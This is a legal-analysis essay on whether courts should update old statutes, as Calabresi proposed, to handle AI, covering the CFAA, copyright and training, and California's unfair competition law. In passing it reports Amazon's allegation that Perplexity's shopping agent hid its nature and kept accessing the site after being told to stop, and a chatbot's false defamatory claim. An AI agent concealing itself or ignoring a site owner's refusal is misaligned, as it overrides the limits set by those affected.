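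Two works on AI reach ideas similar to Calabresi's from different starting points. The title of Cuéllar's *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) echoes Calabresi's, but the introduction makes a different argument and does not mention Calabresi. Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, argued that the common law already regulates AI as a "backstop". If a company relies on an AI system and someone is hurt, a court can ask whether relying on it was reasonable. In 1982 an Arizona court considered a related question, whether a transport company could owe punitive damages for failing to use information technology to keep its drivers from working excessive hours.

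Cuéllar added that judges can do this work only if someone can explain, at least to some degree, how an AI system contributed to a decision. He was describing a power that courts already have when no statute settles the matter, whereas Calabresi wanted them to have a similar power even when one does.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that legislatures should usually leave new technology alone. He does not cite Calabresi. State and federal legislators introduced about 1,000 bills on AI in the first four months of 2025, and Dickinson expects most such laws to age badly. Legislators lack the scattered, practical knowledge needed to write good rules, so they turn to the largest companies for advice, and those companies favour rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. The technology then changes, but the statute is hard to repeal.

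His historical example is the passenger lift. Courts dealt with early accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed operators in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson thinks courts can handle AI in the same way. In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, began a legal complaint over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been in prison for bribery. Dickinson draws on the work of the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to argue that ordinary defamation law already covers such cases. Even though a machine composed the words, a company can be liable if it carelessly designed the system, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

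Accidents involving self-driving cars are harder, because the error may not be traceable to a particular human mistake. Dickinson points out that courts have met this problem before. They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, or make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. He also favours common law statutes, such as the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which already covers websites that trick people into buying subscriptions.

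Dickinson makes a good case against writing narrow rules too early, but his approach is weakest where waiting for an injury would be a mistake. Bennett Moses notes that judges do not ban new kinds of conduct on their own initiative, so if a technology threatens severe or irreversible harm, the decision belongs to the legislature. Dickinson also warns that a bad statute will be hard to repeal, but he offers little else for dealing with one once it exists, which is when Calabresi's proposal applies.

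### Whether the remedy fits the problem

In her 2007 article, Bennett Moses identifies four problems that can follow a new technology. People may want a special law to restrict or encourage it. They may be unsure how existing rules apply. An existing rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. Calabresi was mainly concerned with rules that had lost their justification, but the power to modify a statute would also help with rules that cover too much or too little.

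Often there is no statute about AI to revise. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can already develop the common law, and Calabresi's proposal adds nothing. If people want the government to inspect powerful models before release, a court can't create an inspectorate by declaring an old statute obsolete. At most it could threaten an awkward ruling to make the legislature act, as Calabresi suggested for the railway workers' Act, but that tactic needs an old statute for the court to threaten.

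A new statute may also be wrong from the start. Colorado passed an AI Act in May 2024 that required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by automated systems. Under a twenty-year waiting period like the one in Davies's Minnesota bill, courts could not have revised the Act until May 2044. Before then, they could have interpreted "reasonable care", since judges have long experience with that phrase, but a precise rule in the same Act would have bound them.

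The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, imposed royalties on digital audio recorders and blank media so that copyright owners would be paid for perfect copies. Bennett Moses describes the scheme as almost irrelevant by 2003, because people were copying music on ordinary computers and hard drives, which had many other uses. Under Davies's clock, courts could not have reconsidered the Act until 2012.

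A shorter waiting period would suit AI better, but Davies wanted a long one partly to protect legislative bargains. If the period were only five years, a company that had accepted safety duties in return for limits on lawsuits might soon see a court reconsider those limits.

Calabresi rejected fixed periods, so his version would let a court act sooner. His presumption in favour of old statutes weakens if the technology has changed since the vote or if the legislature acted in a hurry, and both are common with AI. But a recent vote is also strong evidence of support. A three-year-old AI law could be badly mistaken and still have the votes to pass again, in which case its critics would have to persuade the legislature.

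The proposal suits AI best when an old statute is applied to a use its drafters could not have expected, as happens with copyright and the 1986 federal law on computer hacking. Such a statute has had time to lose its support, and courts have decided enough related cases to judge whether it still fits the rest of the law. Even then, a judge must distinguish a statute that has lost its purpose from one whose purpose is sound but whose wording no longer covers the right conduct.

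### Whether courts are any faster

Bennett Moses compared the common law with legislation in 2003 and found both slow. She thought the common law had an advantage after the first decision, because judges can adjust their own rules more easily. Suppose a rule makes anyone driving a horse-drawn carriage pay for injuries to pedestrians, even without negligence. A court probably can't apply the rule to cars if it is in a statute, but if it comes from earlier cases, the court can extend it to cars when the reason for treating carriages strictly also applies to them.

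An English court did something similar in 1955, when it had to decide at what point a contract accepted by telex took effect. Telephone calls and letters followed different rules, and a telex was written like a letter but arrived at once like a call. The court applied the telephone rule. It could settle the question without waiting for Parliament, though either answer would have been defensible.

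Courts have weaknesses that matter for AI. Judges hear one dispute at a time, mostly from the two sides involved, and cross-examination is a poor way to settle honest disagreements between experts. Judges must also keep new rules consistent with old principles. A legislature can commission studies and write a whole scheme at once, but it hears most from organised groups. Before anyone has been defamed online, internet companies have a strong reason to lobby about liability and future victims do not. Once there is a lawsuit, both sides have a reason to argue their case well.

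Bennett Moses therefore advised legislatures to wait to see what courts do with existing common-law rules, and to step in if the results are bad. She did not extend this advice to outdated statutes, which she thought usually only Parliament could fix. She mentioned Calabresi's alternative without judging its merits. She said it would require a "momentous shift" in how judges regard statutes, and that this was unlikely unless legislation prompted it. She was writing about Australia, but American courts' reluctance since 1982 supports her prediction.

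Lawsuits can also end without producing any law. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier. His family argued that the system was defective, and Tesla blamed Huang's inattention. The company settled in 2024, shortly before trial, so no appeal court ruled on who was responsible, and the case left no precedent for judges hearing similar ones.

There is some evidence that American courts have become less willing to break with the past. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, studied 3,976,542 judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000 and measured whether later courts cited each opinion in place of the cases it relied on or alongside them. The score is D = (a − b) / (a + b + c), where a is the number of later cases that cite the opinion but none of the cases it relied on, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only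 the earlier cases. A score near 1 means that the opinion displaced the earlier cases, and a score near −1 means that later courts kept citing them together.

*Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools in 1954, scored 0.33. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had approved segregation, scored 0.03. The average for all opinions fell sharply during the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth, and was about 0.1 when the Court decided *Brown*. The average still declined when the researchers counted only citations from the first twenty years, and when they left c out of the formula.

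Lee and colleagues suggest that judges are overloaded with precedent, because the number of cases has grown much faster than the population. Across the full two centuries, rulings were less disruptive where more cases had accumulated. In the data from 1937 to 2000, that link disappeared once the researchers added measures of the Supreme Court's politics. In the same analysis, they found less disruption in years when the justices were more divided. This result is doubtful, because the measure of division is the same for every court in a given year and the model already includes a separate term for each year. The researchers say their correlations do not establish causes.

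The study is only indirect evidence about how well courts adapt. A judge who applies negligence law to a self-driving car will cite old negligence cases, so the opinion may score low for disruption even though the judge has extended the law to something new. The data also mix common-law rulings with decisions about statutes and the Constitution. The results bear more closely on Calabresi's proposal that courts break openly with old law. His decision to confine this power to each jurisdiction's highest court looks sensible, since US Supreme Court opinions were on average more than three times as disruptive as those of lower federal courts.

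### The executive as a rival

Government agencies can also update old statutes, and for forty years federal courts gave them latitude to do so. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, a court accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The agency could later adopt a different reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress may still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so in the statute.

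*Loper Bright* moved power from agencies to courts without giving courts the power Calabresi wanted. The majority held that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. An agency that wants to apply an old statute to AI now has to persuade a judge that the statute covered such things all along. Agencies were already slow. Dickinson describes how decades of added procedure and fear of lawsuits have led many to issue informal guidance instead of formal rules.

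The executive can move much faster when it already holds a broad power. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked companies to give the government voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the government had in practice created one.

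This was faster than a lawsuit or a new statute, but it lacked much of what Calabresi thought made judicial updating acceptable. He wanted courts to say openly that they were changing the law, but here the government denied requiring licences while it used export powers to control which models stayed available. He also relied on the legislature's freedom to reverse the result. Congress can overturn a court's reading of a statute with an ordinary bill if the president will sign it, but to stop a president from using export controls this way, it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

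## Three older laws applied to AI

American courts are deciding disputes about AI under laws that predate the web. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers, is now at issue in disputes over software agents that shop for people. The Copyright Act of 1976 determines whether companies may train language models on other people's books. In November 2026, a group of nonprofits invoked California's unfair competition law, which dates to 1933, to try to stop the leading AI companies from developing more advanced models. The judges in these disputes have not used Calabresi's doctrine. This reference makes its own assessment of whether each law still fits, whether a legislature would pass it today, and what a court could do about it.

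### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In 1986 a House report described the Act's target as "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". Congress made it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access to them. Dickinson recounts how the law expanded beyond that target. Amendments in the 1990s extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and let private parties sue under it. Meanwhile, computers became common in offices, and employers wrote policies on how staff could use them. If breaking such a policy counted as exceeding authorised access, an employee who checked personal email at work might be committing a federal crime.

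The Supreme Court took up that question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, ran a licence plate through a police database after an acquaintance working with the FBI offered him $5,000. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to Law & Crime's *Amy Coney Barrett Writes for Unusual SCOTUS Majority*.

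The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, relied heavily on the word "so". Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that she took it to mean by the method just mentioned, using a computer. On that reading, people break the law when they open files that are off limits to them on that computer, but not when they open permitted files for a bad reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", and Van Buren was allowed to access the information he obtained. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, including anyone who embellished an online dating profile against a website's rules.

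Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He compared Van Buren to a valet who takes a customer's car for a joyride. He also complained that the majority had used modern habits to decide what was plausible in the 1980s, as if the Congress that passed the first version of the law in 1984 had known how people would use computers in 2021.

Thomas was in effect accusing the majority of updating the statute while claiming to read it, much as Alito had in *Bostock* a year earlier. The accusation is weaker here, because Barrett's argument about "so" doesn't depend on newer developments like online dating. But lower courts had disagreed about this language for years, so the text can't have been as clear as either side claimed, and the warning about turning millions of people into criminals probably helped persuade the majority.

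Calabresi's tests give different answers for different parts of the Act. The ban on breaking into computers passes easily. In *Cybercrime's Scope*, the computer crime scholar Orin Kerr (2003) notes that all fifty states passed computer crime statutes between 1978 and 1999, and that these statutes share the idea of unauthorised access. Congress also amended the federal law in 1990, 1994, 1996 and 2001, so it was not forgotten.

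The weak part of the statute is the idea that breaking a private policy can be a crime. This fits badly with contract law, where someone who breaks a promise normally owes money and does not go to prison, and with the constitutional requirement that people be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids. It is harder to say whether the idea has support. Aaron's Law, a 2013 bill to remove it, died in committee, but on Calabresi's view that proves very little. A court with the power Calabresi proposes could have openly removed that part and left Congress to restore it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court achieved most of the same result by interpreting the statute.

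### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Van Buren* did not settle what counts as a closed gate. Kerr had urged the Court to look for a technological barrier, but Barrett did not decide whether the test depends on one, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. AI agents have made this question important. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of hiding when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked.

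In March 2026 a federal district court, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case went on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. The Ninth Circuit paused the order against Perplexity within days and threw it out on August 4.

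The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the rest of Amazon's hacking claim failed once the court decided this. The judges did not have to decide whether Amazon's objections had closed a gate. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made its customers criminals. They kept the holding narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

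Judge Milan Smith did discuss policy openly in one part of the opinion. He wrote that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Judges may say such things when they decide whether to grant an injunction, because they have to weigh the public interest, but they may not do the same when they decide what a statute means.

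Amazon asked for a rehearing and, according to MLex (2026), argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents and should set the terms on which agents enter. The court left its ruling in place on September 10. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling concerned only the temporary order, so the lawsuit is still undecided.

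Calabresi expected well-connected parties that lost in court to turn to the legislature, but Amazon has had other options. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That September, Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and told shoppers that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use. If a company can get much of what it wants through contracts and software, it may not take the question to Congress at all after losing in court.

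The reasoning may also not last. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a company that does enough to help its users could cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible for the access. A customer who asks an agent for a particular brand of coffee is plainly using a tool, but it is less clear who is accessing a website when an agent works for days on a vague instruction and chooses the sites itself. Congress did not consider that question in 1986, and the word "access" does little to settle it.

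### Fairness to defendants

Davies left crime out of his Minnesota bill, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows why. A court can narrow a criminal statute without injustice to the defendant, who goes free, but if it widens the statute, it may punish someone for an act that looked legal at the time.

The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). Two Black students had sat down in the restaurant area of a South Carolina drugstore and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. The state's trespass statute covered only people who entered after a warning. South Carolina's highest court read it to also cover people who refused to leave, and upheld the students' convictions. The Supreme Court reversed them because the students could not have foreseen that reading. Their situation is fairly close to that of an AI agent that stays on a website after the site's owner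 objects.

Judges could protect the defendant in court by applying the wider reading only to future cases, as Calabresi suggested for new rules. But they would then be announcing a new crime, and the Supreme Court has said since 1812 that federal courts have no power to do that. This problem also arises in civil cases, because the same words in the Act define both the crime and the private claim. A ruling that widened "access" to help Amazon would normally widen it for prosecutors too.

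A power to update this statute could therefore be used to narrow it but not to extend it to new kinds of harm. That is fair to defendants, but it can leave other people unprotected. After *Van Buren*, a police officer who uses a valid login to look up a former girlfriend's address does not break this federal law, and she must rely on state law, which may not cover it.

### The Copyright Act of 1976

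In *Zombie Copyright*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2026) marked the Copyright Act's fiftieth anniversary on October 19 by calling its switch to automatic protection an accidental disaster. Authors previously had to claim protection. The change seemed harmless in 1976 because copyright law mostly affected businesses. Twenty years later, emailing a photograph to a friend made several copies, so the law affected ordinary people too. Lessig objects that a statute written for the conditions of 1976 now governs very different ones, and that nobody accountable to voters has a clear way to ask whether its balance still makes sense.

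This is close to Calabresi's case for a second look. But Lessig's own history suggests that a second look might disappoint him. Congress returned to copyright when the internet arrived, and it gave record labels and film studios much of what they wanted, because consumers had few lobbyists. If a court sent the Act back today, the same industries would lobby again, as would AI companies rich enough to oppose them. Automatic protection also fits the surrounding law reasonably well, since the main international copyright treaty requires it for foreign works.

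For AI training, the fair use doctrine is more useful to courts than a power to send the Act back. American judges developed it in the nineteenth century to excuse some copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, and Congress wrote it into the 1976 Act. The Act requires judges to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original, but it doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. Judges who adapt fair use to AI are doing what Congress asked, since the House committee wrote in its report on the bill that there was "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially while technology was changing rapidly.

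In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on books is fair use, and their reasoning differed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use. He likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model can flood the market with competing books as no pupil can, and he said that such copying would often be illegal.

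On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the AI developer ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court found no fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, which produces new text or images. Whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use therefore remains open.

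The three results conflict less than they seem to. ROSS used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw, while the authors suing Meta failed to prove that its model had replaced their books. Much of the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria is about what counts as harm to a market, a question Congress left to judges. Settling such questions in court can be slow. Westlaw's owner sued ROSS in 2020, the start-up closed the following year, and the appeals court ruled more than five years after that.

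The legal scholar Mira Moldawer argues that market practice, the speed of technology and non-enforcement are wearing away copyright law's authority without any repeal. She calls this "digital desuetude" in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Moldawer on the Digital Desuetude of Copyright* (2026). She wants lawyers to look for the law's legitimacy in changing custom, as the philosopher David Hume did, rather than in fixed ideas about authorship.

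This has some truth as a description of what AI companies did when they collected their training data, but it is premature as an account of the law. West Virginia's test for desuetude required a conspicuous policy of not enforcing the statute, and copyright owners are energetically enforcing copyright law. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors and news publishers were still suing OpenAI and Microsoft in November.

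Another part of the same Act gives judges much less freedom. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named a machine he had built as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The Act does not define "author", but the court found that its other provisions assume an author is human. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, it can pass to a widow or widower, and an author must be able to sign a transfer. The court relied on these provisions and did not ask what "author" ought to mean now.

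The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. It refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was himself the author, because he had raised it too late. The judges wrote that there would be "time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with creative machines far more capable than Thaler's.

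Calabresi's doctrine would probably have produced the same result. The human-author requirement fits the rest of the Act very well, and there is no sign that Congress would vote to give copyrights to machines. But every provision the court relied on dates from a time when only people wrote books, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that the rule still makes sense. It does show that a court could not simply add machines to the list of authors, because a legislature would have to decide how long machines' copyrights last and who owns them.

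### The suit against frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

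The unfair competition law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" and lets a judge order a company to stop. The California Supreme Court explained why the law is so broad in *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972), a case about a debt collector that sued people in the wrong counties so that they would not turn up to defend themselves. The court said that lawmakers could not list every scheme in advance, so they used sweeping language to let judges stop wrongful business conduct wherever it appeared.

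A statute like this hardly needs an updating doctrine. It fits the surrounding law almost automatically, because a practice is "unlawful" under it if it breaks some other law, and those other laws change. It also has fairly recent support from California's voters, who in 2004 approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits to parties that had lost money or property but left the definition of unfair competition alone. The nonprofits will have to meet that condition, though the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet it by showing that it diverted resources to respond to the practice.

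The harder problem is the word "unfair". If a judge may call the development of a dangerous technology unfair, the statute lets one person make a decision that most people would expect a legislature to make. California's supreme court addressed this danger in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute between businesses over cut-price mobile phones. It said that judges may not simply impose their own ideas of fairness. A business that accuses a competitor of unfairness must connect the claim to a policy the legislature has declared, or to harm to competition. Courts have not settled whether the same test applies when consumers sue. Where it applies, it works rather like Calabresi's test of fit, since the judge has to find support in the surrounding law.

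That law gives the nonprofits limited help. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a weaker bill, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The companies can argue that the state has considered the risk and chosen disclosure. The nonprofits can reply that requiring developers to publish a safety plan does not permit them to endanger the public. Both arguments are reasonable, but a judge who stopped development altogether would go well beyond anything the elected branches have agreed to.

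Calabresi's reasoning about the burden of inertia gives the nonprofits some support, because companies that lost in court would immediately take the issue to the California legislature, which would have to decide. But he wanted to use this pressure on old statutes, where the court could point to a trend in the law. Here the judge would also have to define which models are too advanced and supervise the laboratories, with only the parties' experts for help. California courts sometimes decline to use this statute when a case would draw them into complex economic policy, and they would have good reason to decline here.

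### What separates the three laws

Calabresi's power would make the most difference to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress wrote a rule against break-ins before computers became part of ordinary life, and judges who want to limit the rule now have to do it through narrow readings of words such as "so" and "access". With fair use, Congress gave judges a standard and expected them to develop it, so critics can say that Alsup or Chhabria weighed the factors badly, but not that either judge took over Congress's job. California's legislature went further and gave judges very little guidance on what "unfair" means. Judges there need no more power, and Calabresi's two tests would be more useful as limits on the power they already have.
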